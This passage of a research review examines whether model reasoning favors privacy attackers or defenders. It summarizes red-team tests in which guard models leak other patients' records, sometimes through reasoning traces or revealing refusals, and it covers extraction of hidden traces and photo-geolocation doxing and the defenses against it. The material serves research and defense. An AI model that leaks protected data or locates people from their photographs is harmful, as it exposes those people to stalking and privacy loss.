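Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested guards that hold records about several people. In an invented hospital portal, for example, the model had the records of the logged-in patient and two others, with a rule never to pass on anyone else's data. The logged-in patient was the attacker and used ordinary requests, sometimes asking directly for another patient's data and sometimes giving a wrong social security number for that patient and inviting the model to correct it.

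The table shows answer leaks when reasoning is off and when it is on, along with the share of replies that leaked in either the answer or the trace.

| Test | Answer leaks, reasoning off | Answer leaks, reasoning on | Answer or trace leaks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining tools, average of four models | 89.4% | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Other people's records, Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Other people's records, Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 87% |
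| Other people's records, Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The results for Qwen3 8B fit the objection exactly, since reasoning made its answers more private but increased total exposure. The effect depended heavily on which model served as the guard. Reasoning made the answers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, less private even before counting the traces. Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly leaked anywhere. Across all the models that could reason, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked only in the trace. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce leakage in any of them.

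From these figures, we can estimate how well hidden a trace must be for reasoning to be worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the wrong person obtains the trace. Total exposure with reasoning on is the share of replies whose answers leak plus $q$ times the share that leak only in the trace. For Qwen3 8B, this is $42 + 23q$ percent, compared with 55 percent without reasoning, so reasoning reduces exposure if $q$ is below about 57%. For the tool benchmark, the threshold is about 73%. For Apertus 8B, reasoning increases exposure even if nobody sees the trace.

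The calculation assumes that all leaks are equally serious and that traces containing leaks are no easier to obtain than others. Still, it shows that the objection is strongest when the trace is displayed, because $q$ is then 1. When outsiders can extract the trace only some of the time, the improvement in the answers can easily outweigh the extra exposure.

### Hiding, filtering or localizing the trace

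Hiding the trace, as OpenAI already does, lowers $q$ but doesn't bring it to zero. In a public contest, participants got two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. In 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden traces from commercial services.

Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to prevent unsafe actions the model takes while it reasons. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* reports a simulation in which models could call outside software while reasoning. One model avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with 8,000 tokens. The simulation is a proof of concept, because the models had no built-in ability to use tools this way.

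Some providers show customers a summary of the trace instead of the original, but the summary may still reveal the secret. In the password tests by Sam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked a secret in its answers to unauthorized users, but its summaries often contained the password. In one summary, the model quoted the password and then explained that it couldn't tell a campfire story without it.

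A filter can remove private details before anyone sees the trace. This should reduce utility less than the placeholder test by Green and colleagues, because the model can finish its answer using the original trace and the filter changes only the copy that others see. Finding the details is the difficult part. Ahrend and colleagues compared simple pattern rules, a basic statistical classifier, GLiNER2 (a small program built to recognize names and similar items), and two language models used as judges.

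They scored each filter from 0 to 1 on how well it caught leaks without raising false alarms, giving social security and credit card numbers nine times the weight of names and job titles. Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on the outputs of Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, but only 0.26 on those of DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2 had the best average, at 0.84, and never scored below 0.62. No filter scored above 0.64 on DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the longest responses in the study. The researchers suspect that its long reasoning rewords personal details in ways that the filters miss. If so, filters will work worst on the guards that reason most, but one model is weak evidence for this.

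Another approach changes how the model writes its trace. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity on prompts that led to leaks with its activity on prompts that didn't, and used the difference to steer the model while it ran. Leakage in the traces fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B, with no loss of utility, and from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, with a small loss. The method needs no retraining, but most of the leaks remained.

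Finally, users could run the guard on their own devices. Ahrend and colleagues suggest running the sensitive steps locally and sending only general reasoning to a larger remote model. This would keep private details out of a provider's logs, but the guard could still include its reasoning in an answer or reveal it in response to a carefully worded prompt. A local guard also has to be small. In the first benchmark that Green and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model avoided inappropriate disclosures in 72% of its answers, compared with 89% for its 70-billion-parameter counterpart.

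### What a guard can reveal without showing its trace

Reasoning can also help an attacker who sees only the answer. Otroshi Shahreza had the logged-in user ask for something the model would have to work out from another person's record, such as the age difference between the user and that person, or whether the person had a mental-health diagnosis. To rule out lucky guesses, each question came in two versions, with one fact in the record changed to change the correct answer. Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 19% of pairs without reasoning and 75% with it. A filter that looks for names and identifying numbers would let through answers such as "yes" or "12".

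Even a refusal can reveal private information. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. If half the people in the records have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the chance that a given person has one from 50% to 75%. The refusal rates differed because the model checked the record before deciding whether the question was sensitive.

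Gemma 4 shows that a guard can avoid this. With reasoning on, the 12-billion-parameter version stopped answering these derived questions entirely, and the larger version almost entirely. Their reasoning traces still restated the record in more than 60% of cases.

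## The case that the advantage changes with the level of investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe conflicts in which increased investment by both sides helps attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. The arguments so far assume that extra reasoning shifts the balance in only one direction. If privacy inference follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern instead, experiments at small budgets could favor attackers and experiments at large budgets could favor defenders without contradicting each other.

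Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective.

### Two sides searching for the same ten bugs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model concerns zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the software's makers have not. A program has $N$ vulnerabilities, and no new ones appear. Each unit of effort uncovers one on average, the two sides search independently, and the defender patches everything it finds. If $A$ is the attacker's effort and $D$ the defender's, the expected number of zero days is

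$$E[S] = \min\{N,A\} \times \frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}$$

This is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. The table shows the result for ten vulnerabilities.

| Defender's effort | Zero days for an attacker who spends the same | Effort an attacker needs for one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
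| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When each side invests one unit, the two will probably find different vulnerabilities, so the attacker can usually exploit the ones it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation, and the attacker benefits more from it as investment rises to five units each. Beyond that, the defender has found most of the vulnerabilities and the gaps start to close. At ten units no gaps remain, a state called defensive saturation. The ratio-for-success, which is the defender's effort divided by the effort the attacker needs, rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls to zero.

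In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for vulnerabilities does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In this model, his argument holds only while both sides search very little.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks real software is approaching saturation. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. A scan with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to only 22 fixes. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. But the jump from 22 to 271 suggests that a search can miss many vulnerabilities, and nobody knows yet how many the newer model missed.

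Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, as long as they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. They may not be able to. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts the results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vulnerability-finding program, from 23,019 finds down to 88 advisories. The chart's intermediate stages include 1,006 vulnerabilities that nobody had patched yet.

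### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, although it can also arise without them.

| Condition | In software | In a rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| **Local defense superiority:** an attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage | A patched vulnerability is useless | A deleted clue reveals nothing |
| **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to get through where the defender has less coverage | The attacker finds a bug the defender missed | The attacker notices a clue the anonymizer left in |
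| **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender covers everything | The defender finds every bug | The anonymizer removes every clue |
| **Aggregative success:** the attack fails if it fails everywhere, but one breach is enough to matter | One zero day is useful | One clue can give away the city |

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, and each one has some chance of missing. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of them hit. On average, one missile gets through if the enemy fires ten, and ten get through if it fires a hundred, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

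The argument also applies only to changes in quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast the invention of the dreadnought battleship with the later race to build more of them, and argue that the effects of larger numbers are easier to predict. Giving the same model more tokens is a change in quantity, but giving it web search is closer to introducing a new weapon, because it lets the attacker use clues that were useless before.

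### A text with ten clues

The following toy model applies the argument to privacy. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result, and its numbers don't come from data. A text contains ten clues to its author's city. The anonymizer removes each clue with probability $d$, and the attacker notices each remaining clue with probability $a$, independently of the anonymizer. One clue that survives and that the attacker notices is enough to identify the city. The attacker's chance of success is

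$$1-(1-a(1-d))^{10}$$

| $a$ and $d$ | Success if one clue is enough | Success if the attacker needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.4% |

A clue helps the attacker only if the attacker notices it and the anonymizer misses it. If both sides are equally likely to notice a clue, this happens most often when that probability is 0.5. Adding more clues to the text makes the attack more likely to succeed, but the peak stays at 0.5. The peak also stays there when the attacker needs two clues, as when a mention of a ferry fits both Halifax and Vancouver until a second detail rules one out.

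In the model, the attacker's improvement matters more when both sides are weak, and the anonymizer's matters more when both are strong. When both are at 0.1, an attacker who improves to 0.2 raises the success rate from 61% to 86%, while an anonymizer that improves to 0.2 lowers it only to 57%. When both are at 0.9, an attacker who improves to 0.99 raises the rate only from 61% to 65%. If the anonymizer then reaches 0.99 too, the rate falls to 9%. A good attacker already notices nearly every clue the anonymizer leaves, so its success depends mainly on how many clues are left.

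The number of reasoning tokens needed to reach each detection rate is unknown. If every 1,000 tokens caught half of the clues a model had missed so far, the model would reach a detection rate of 0.5 with 1,000 tokens, 0.9 with about 3,300 and 0.99 with about 6,600. But longer reasoning can stop helping, as it did in the budget-forcing experiments on math problems. If both sides stalled at 0.6, the attack would still succeed 94% of the time, and more reasoning wouldn't get either side to the high detection rates that favor the defender.

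### When both sides notice the same clues

The results so far are for two sides that notice clues independently. If they use the same model and notice exactly the same clues, the attacker gains nothing at equal budgets, however small. Partial overlap also helps the defender. The attacker's best result falls from 94% to 74% if the two sides notice or miss half of the clues together and the rest independently, and to 22% if they notice or miss nine-tenths together.

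Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that automated tools would find the same vulnerabilities more often than people do, and their analysis shows that this would favor defenders. Before language models, such overlap was fairly rare. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) estimates that 12.7% of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities had more than one independent discoverer.

Linux kernel maintainers now constantly receive duplicate bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. Duplicates now arrive daily, which had never happened before. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) reports that different groups submit the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*,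 blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

However, more thorough searching also produces duplicates, even when the searchers have nothing in common, so duplicates don't prove that the tools are alike. If a program has ten bugs and two people each find one at random, they will usually find different ones. If each finds eight, at least six must be the same. Either explanation for duplicates is good for defenders, since it means that they are finding what attackers find.

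There is less evidence of this kind for privacy. Li, Wen and Li built an anonymizer that attacks its own rewrites before choosing one. They repeated some of their tests on 17 rewritten interviews on the same day, and the outcome changed for none, one or two of the 17, depending on the attacking model. An author who tests a draft against a model may therefore learn a lot about what that model will do later. But most attacks on these rewrites failed, so two runs would often agree anyway. The test also didn't record which clues the model found in each run.

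An author also can't choose which model the attacker uses. GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from one set of 53 rewritten interviews, while GPT-5.1 identified four and Gemini 3 Flash identified none.

### Where texts differ from software

Clues often work in combination. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Removing any one of the three would protect most of these people, but an anonymizer that considers each detail separately might remove none of them. Combination makes clues harder to recognize but doesn't rule out saturation. In the toy model, the two-clue column has the same shape as the one-clue column.

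New clues keep arriving, and that is a bigger problem. When both sides are at 0.99, the attack succeeds 9% of the time against a text with ten clues. If the author keeps posting until there are a hundred clues, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. A prolific author is in much the same position as the ship under missile fire, and stays safe only if the anonymizer's miss rate falls at least as fast as the number of clues grows.

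*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a version of this for attacks on AI systems. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks and each round of testing finds any given unfixed one with probability at least $\epsilon$. If every repair works and lasts, the chance that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$. If there are ten clues and each round of checking has a 50% chance of catching each remaining clue, the chance that any clue survives ten rounds is less than 1%. If each round has only a 10% chance of catching each clue, getting below 1% takes 66 rounds.

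Repairs are much faster when each one fixes several problems. In one of their examples, each round tests one attack at random. With ten attacks, fixing them one by one takes about 29 rounds on average. If the ten form two equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, the average is three rounds. An anonymizer could do something similar by removing all local references after finding one.

If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender may eventually stop each one but never be safe from all of them at once. The requirement that repairs last is also hard to meet in privacy, because deleting a mention of the noon gun from one post doesn't stop the author from mentioning it again a month later. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, raise a similar objection about software, which rarely stays the same and can gain vulnerabilities from new features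 and even bug fixes. Mozilla acknowledges the risk that AI-written code could make bugs more complex faster than it makes them easier to find.

Saturation also fails if the author can't remove a clue. Suppose a friend replies to the nurse's anonymized post with "How's Halifax?" In the toy model, adding one such clue to the other ten changes the attacker's success rates to 65%, 97%, 96% and 99%. The defensive half of the curve disappears because a better attacker is more likely to notice the friend's reply, and the anonymizer can't remove it. The same happens when the author won't remove a clue because the post would be useless without it, as with the career question about a published paper. But if the attacker needs two clues, one permanent clue isn't enough, and the success rate at 0.99 is again only 9%.

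Murphy and Stone object mainly that the argument assumes defenders will invest at all. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. People who post online probably invest even less. In the toy model, an attacker facing an author who removes no clues succeeds 65% of the time at 0.1 and 99.9% at 0.5, so more investment can only help the attacker in this case. Even a careful defender may have good reason to stop early, since Majumdar and Chavan show that deterring an attacker completely can cost more than the harm it would prevent.

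### Finding where current systems are on the curve

Li, Wen and Li's results give some idea of how close anonymizers are to saturation. The study started with 53 interviews whose subjects an earlier attack had identified, so the texts were unusually revealing. It measured utility as the share of useful fact pairs, such as a person's job and how they use AI, that a reader can still recover.

| Defense | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
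|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 96% |
| Li, Wen and Li's method, eight fixed traits | 8 | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Li, Wen and Li's method, traits added for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72% |
| Adding random noise to word choices, strongest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With the fixed list, the anonymizer looked for standard traits such as age, location and occupation. In the other version, a model that could search the web added anything else that might identify the particular person. This cut the number of identifications by more than half with almost no loss of utility, so the attackers had evidently been exploiting gaps in the fixed list. Only the noise-based method stopped all three attackers, and it left nothing useful in the text. Even zero identifications out of 53 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%.

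Only the defense changed in these experiments, so the results don't show which half of the curve the anonymizers are on. The halves differ only in what happens when both sides improve. Duan and colleagues measured their anonymizer's token use with and without the checking step. If they had also raised the attacker's budget, they would have had two points on the curve.

A more direct method would be to have people mark every clue in a set of texts, then record which clues the attacker notices and which the anonymizer removes at several reasoning budgets. This would show how much those two sets of clues overlap and whether the anonymizer removes more than half of all the clues. Half is the turning point in the toy model if both sides are equally good.

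On real posts, where the number of clues is unknown, researchers could borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two anonymizers search the same post independently and each finds six clues, four of which are the same. The estimated total is $6 \times 6 / 4 = 9$. Together they have found eight, so about one is left. The anonymizers should be different models, since two runs of the same model may miss the same clues, which would make the estimate too low. Repeating the estimate as an author keeps posting would show whether clues accumulate faster than the anonymizers can remove them.

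## Whether further attacker reasoning defeats a defense already applied

The defender's work ends when a rewritten text or edited photograph is posted, but an attacker can keep reasoning about it. Defenders who test a draft on their own model assume that later attackers won't find much more in it. The argument that more reasoning favors attackers rests on the opposite assumption, that an attacker who reasons for longer will eventually find whatever the defender missed.

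Photographs offer the clearest tests of this, because researchers have run attacks and defenses against each other on the same images.

### Locating a photograph

Newspapers reported in 2019 that a man had assaulted a Japanese pop singer after working out where she lived from reflections in her selfies. To test how well models can locate homes from photographs, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California with their own phones, including staged selfies near private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They also asked 268 people with no particular experience of locating photographs.

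The people located 6% of the photographs to within 564 meters, the distance within which California's privacy law treats a location as precise. With one guess, GPT-5 located 17% that closely and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 20%. With three guesses, GPT-5 located 22%. The researchers composed some scenes to include house numbers and license plates, so ordinary snapshots may be harder to locate.

These scores count a refusal as a failure. GPT-4o answered only 13% of the requests, but nearly half of its answers were within 564 meters of the true location. GPT-4.1 answered 83%, and about a sixth of its answers were that close. A model can therefore raise its overall score by refusing less, without getting better at locating photographs.

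Reasoning can have the same effect. Luo and colleagues told four models, none of them running in a built-in reasoning mode, to list the clues in a photograph before answering. For photographs the models had already been willing to locate, the share they placed within 564 meters of the true location rose by about five percentage points on average. For photographs they had declined to locate, the models now answered 74% to 100% of the requests but placed only 3% to 12% within that distance.

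### Reasoning effort against a hidden change

The defense in *Hiding in Plain Sight* barely changes how a photograph looks to people. It rebuilds the photograph with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the software runs the partly generated image through GeoCLIP, a small model that matches images to coordinates, and adjusts the image so that GeoCLIP matches it to a false location. These adjustments are intended to mislead commercial models in the same way.

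On photographs of people in private spaces, the defense reduced the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km from 19% to 2%. It was less effective at hiding the city, as GPT-5 still placed 33% within 25 km, down from 59%. Three human evaluators gave the protected images more than 4.85 out of 5 for looking natural and resembling the originals.

The researchers then changed the attacker's reasoning effort on a smaller set of photographs that were especially easy to locate. For Claude Opus 4.5 they set a token budget instead.

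| Attacker's setting | Unprotected: answered | Unprotected: within 1 km | Protected: answered | Protected: within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 80% | 23.3% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5, medium | 90% | 13.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 100% | 20.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4,096 tokens | 90% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 8,192 tokens | 93.3% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
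| Claude Opus 4.5, 16,384 tokens | 96.7% | 16.7% | 96.7% | 6.7% |

At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5 attempted to locate unprotected photographs more often, but its accuracy did not improve. It placed 29% of the photographs it answered within 1 km of their true location at low effort, 15% at medium and 20% at high. On protected photographs, its success was the same at every effort level.

The paper concludes that attackers can't get around the defense by changing the reasoning effort. The results are consistent with this but too few to establish it. The paper reports a test on 150 photographs, but every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that there were only 30. If so, GPT-5 located two protected photographs at each level of effort, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1% to 22%. High effort could have doubled the true success rate without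 the test detecting it.

Extra reasoning effort didn't help GPT-5 on unprotected photographs either. So even with a larger sample, the test couldn't show whether the defense would withstand an attacker that does benefit from reasoning longer.

Attackers did better when they used extra computation to combine several models' answers instead of reasoning for longer. When GPT-5.4 combined the answers of five models, it placed 10% of the protected photographs within 1 km and 33% within 25 km. GPT-5 alone, at its default setting, placed none within 1 km and 20% within 25 km.

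The researchers also cleaned the protected photographs by passing them through another diffusion model, which strips out hidden changes. Claude Opus 4.5 then placed 13% of them within 1 km, compared with none before cleaning. It placed 20% of the unprotected photographs that close after the same cleaning, so cleaning removed most of the protection at street level. Cleaning helped GPT-5 less at that distance, but cut its average error from 194 km to 50 km.

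Cleaning the picture helps the attacker where further reasoning doesn't, because the clues are still there. A person who knows the street would recognize it, and the hidden change only makes the model misread the picture. McDonald and colleagues found with their altered waterbird that a model that has misread an image can't recover the right answer by reasoning about it.

### Planting clues to a false location

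The attack and defense in *Not Where You Think* work on clues that people can see. The researchers collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. In their attack, GeoTrace, a model first lists the clues in a photograph without guessing where it was taken. It then uses web searches to narrow the location from country to region, city and street, and checks that its conclusions are consistent.

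GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% of the photographs within 1 km when given a plain request, 11.1% with web search added, and 17.0% with GeoTrace. More reasoning seems to have helped here, although GeoTrace also directs the searches and tells the model what to look for.

Small details mattered most for exact locations. Signs appeared in 69% of the reasoning traces that placed a photograph within 1 km of its true location, while vegetation and climate mainly helped to identify the region. The defense, GeoShift, therefore edits the small details and leaves the landscape alone. A model chooses a distant place with similar scenery, plans a few changes to match that place, and passes them to an image editor. In a photograph of a historic ship in San Diego, the editor changed the ship's name from *Surprise* to *Endeavour*, replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney", and turned the American flag into an Australian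 one. The attacking model then placed the ship in Sydney.

The researchers tested two attacking models against two defending models, using GeoTrace each time.

| Attacker and distance | No defense | Defended by Qwen3-VL 30B | Defended by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, within 1 km | 16.95% | 5.52% | 2.48% |
| GPT-5-mini, within 25 km | 48.38% | 18.10% | 9.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, within 1 km | 25.71% | 9.33% | 3.81% |
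| Gemini 3 Flash, within 25 km | 58.48% | 25.71% | 12.00% |

Even the weaker defender cut the attacker's rate of guessing within 1 km of the true location by about two-thirds. The researchers argue that defending is easier because the attacker must find the one true location, while the defender only has to make some false location plausible.

The attacker succeeded less often when both sides used stronger models. GPT-5-mini located 5.5% of the photographs defended by Qwen to within 1 km, while Gemini located 3.8% of those defended by Gemini. The stronger defender's images also resembled the originals more closely, so the improvement didn't come from heavier editing. This result resembles the defensive half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but the experiment varied model strength, not reasoning budget. Gemini was also both attacker and defender in the stronger pairing, and its defenses may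 have been especially effective against its own attacks.

An altered picture can closely resemble the original and still fail to serve its purpose. Someone who wants to show friends a ship in San Diego has little use for a photograph of a ship in Sydney. Kim and colleagues' rules for text would forbid this kind of invention.

### Why redirecting works better than removing

Removing clues from the photographs was less effective than redirecting the model with GeoShift. After the clues were removed, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location and 44.0% within 25 km, compared with 2.5% and 9.1% under GeoShift. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with blurring, which hid the obvious clues but left other ways to infer the location.

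Suppose a photograph was taken in either San Diego or Sydney. A street sign makes San Diego 100 times as likely as Sydney, and everything else in the photograph, taken alone, makes it five times as likely. If the clues are independent, the attacker multiplies the two ratios and finds San Diego 500 times as likely.

| What the defender does to the sign | Odds from the sign | Odds from the rest | San Diego against Sydney |
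|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 100 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| Removes it | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Replaces it with a Sydney sign | 1 to 100 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Replaces it, but the attacker ignores it | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Removing the sign leaves San Diego as the most likely location, because the rest of the scene still favors it. A false sign outweighs that evidence. An attacker who realizes the sign is false can disregard it, but is then no better off than if the sign had been removed, since the original is gone.

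Better reasoning could therefore help an attacker see through false clues, but not restore deleted details. The gap between 2.5% and 10.9% is a rough estimate of how much an attacker might recover by spotting every false clue, though the two defenses may not have edited the same details.

In 65% of the cases where the stronger defender failed, the attacking model detected conflicting clues and rejected the edits. In the other 35%, the scene contained a distinctive combination of features that small edits couldn't disguise. More edits did not mean better protection, since photographs that the attacker still placed within 1 km of their true location had received slightly more generated edits, on average, than those it placed more than 200 km away.

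The researchers then gave the attacking models new instructions based on knowledge of the defense. Telling them to go by overall appearance made little difference. Telling them to discard conflicting clues helped Gemini 3 Flash mainly at coarse distances, raising the share it placed within 200 km from 22% to 32%.

Allowing three guesses worked best, and it is a realistic attack because a stalker can visit three addresses. Gemini's success within 1 km rose from 3.8% to 9.0%, and GPT-5-mini's from 2.5% to 5.1%. Within 25 km, GPT-5-mini's success tripled, from 9% to 27%. Three guesses would help on unprotected photographs too, but a threefold increase suggests that the true city often remained among the attacker's top candidates, ranked just below the false one.

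A set of photographs may be harder to defend. If GeoShift moves one picture of a house to Sydney and another to Cape Town, an attacker who compares them will know that at least one location is false. The researchers suggest giving all pictures of a place the same false location, but they haven't tested this. In a test reported in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, GPT-5.4 combined Claude's analyses of sets of three protected photographs from the same area. It placed 44% of the sets within 25 km, compared with 27% of single protected photographs. The paper reports 50 sets, but the percentages don't fit that number, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

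### Stronger attackers on anonymized writing

For text, the question is partly whether a more thorough attacker would find things that an ordinary one misses. Ebrahimi (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Text Anonymization*, a master's thesis, tested four attackers within the adversarial procedure that Staab and colleagues designed:

- one that looked only for explicit statements about the author
- one that looked for statements and signs in the writing style, using a single prompt
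- a pair that divided these two tasks and worked separately
- a pair in which the style specialist saw the other's findings first

GPT-4o acted as every attacker and also rewrote the texts, over two rounds. The attackers' three guesses included the right answer 37% to 39% of the time before rewriting and 24% to 27% afterwards. No difference between the attacker designs was statistically significant.

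Each design tested its rewrites with its own attacker, so a better attacker could have improved the rewrites but also made the test harder, hiding any benefit. Three of the designs include the specialist in explicit statements, so its accuracy can be compared across them. Its accuracy after rewriting was 24%, 23% and 26%, so the more elaborate attackers don't seem to have produced better rewrites.

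Ebrahimi concludes that the main limit is local rewriting. An anonymizer can replace a phrase that reveals a job, but age or gender may show in vocabulary and sentence structure throughout the text. In the pair that worked separately, the specialist in explicit statements cited evidence for 42% of its guesses before rewriting and 33% afterwards, while the style specialist cited evidence for 46% both times.

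That support is weaker than it appears. The style specialist's accuracy still fell from 35% to 21%, so much of the evidence it continued to cite must have been misleading. The anonymizer also changed only 37 of the 100 invented profiles, which left little opportunity for any attacker design to make a difference. In a small follow-up, telling the anonymizer to rewrite more aggressively lowered utility from 0.94 to 0.81 without improving privacy.

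The experiment varied the prompts rather than the reasoning budget, and its attackers could not search the web. Wen and Li point out that earlier tests of text defenses also left out attackers who can search. In their own tests, described earlier, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did better at higher effort against every defense that altered the text. More reasoning can therefore overcome a defense already in place, at least when the attacker also searches more.

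As with photographs, replacing details with plausible false ones protected people much better there than masking them did. A search engine can still find someone from the details that masking leaves, whereas a false employer sends the search to the wrong company.

### The limit on reasoning without new information

By the data-processing inequality, reasoning alone can't add information about the author's city, $Y$, to what the attacker already has. If that is only the published text, $X'$, and a trained model, $M$, the limit on the attacker's guess, $G$, has two parts:

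$$I(Y;G) \le I(Y;X') + I(Y;M \mid X')$$

The first term on the right is what the text reveals by itself. The second is what the model adds from its stored knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this for obscure facts, where the question gives no hint of the answer and only the model's knowledge counts. Their proof covers long chains of thought, voting and any other way of repeatedly querying the same model. They also use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to turn the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If there are $m$ equally likely answers and the attacker has $I$ bits of information about the right one, then

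$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \ge 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

Suppose an author could live in any of 1,024 towns, and the text and model together provide an average of three bits of information about which one. The attacker must then be wrong at least 60% of the time, however long it reasons. The average would be three bits if 30% of authors gave their town away completely and the rest revealed nothing.

This is an upper limit, and an actual attacker may be far below it. Zhao and colleagues call a task compute-limited if the model has the information but hasn't made full use of it, and information-limited if the information isn't there. Reasoning can help only with compute-limited tasks. For example, if five weak clues in a post together fit one town, finding that town is compute-limited for a model that has used only three of them.

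In experiments with 14 reasoning models and no web access, more reasoning rarely improved factual recall. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on one set of questions rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Across the models, most new errors were on questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less. Similarly, extra effort led GPT-5 to give more answers about unprotected photographs, but not more correct ones.

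Search changes this because each page the model reads can add information. On questions that require facts from hard-to-find documents, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool, and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gain with search is close to what Wen and Li measured when the same model used high reasoning effort to identify interviewees.

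Longer reasoning may even help a defender who plants false clues. Zhao and colleagues examined reasoning traces in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. The model then spent much of its reasoning inventing support for that answer. An attacker's model that settles early on Sydney because of a planted clue could do the same, or it could use the extra reasoning to notice that the trees don't match. Nobody has tested which happens more often at higher effort.

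### What later models can recover

The limit applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of outside sources, but published material remains available after better models and new sources appear. When Ko and colleagues repeated the 2008 attack on the Netflix ratings, GPT-5 identified more people than the original algorithm. The ratings already contained the extra information, but the original algorithm did not use it.

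Hidden changes to photographs seem especially likely to lose their effect over time. They exploit the way particular models process images, and *Not Where You Think* argues that they may stop working as new models arrive. *Hiding in Plain Sight* already provides some evidence of this. It reports that GeoShield, an earlier defense of this kind, weakens against newer models that reason better. GeoShield hardly protected photographs from Claude Opus 4.5, which located 17.1% of them to within 1 km with the defense and 19.4% without it.

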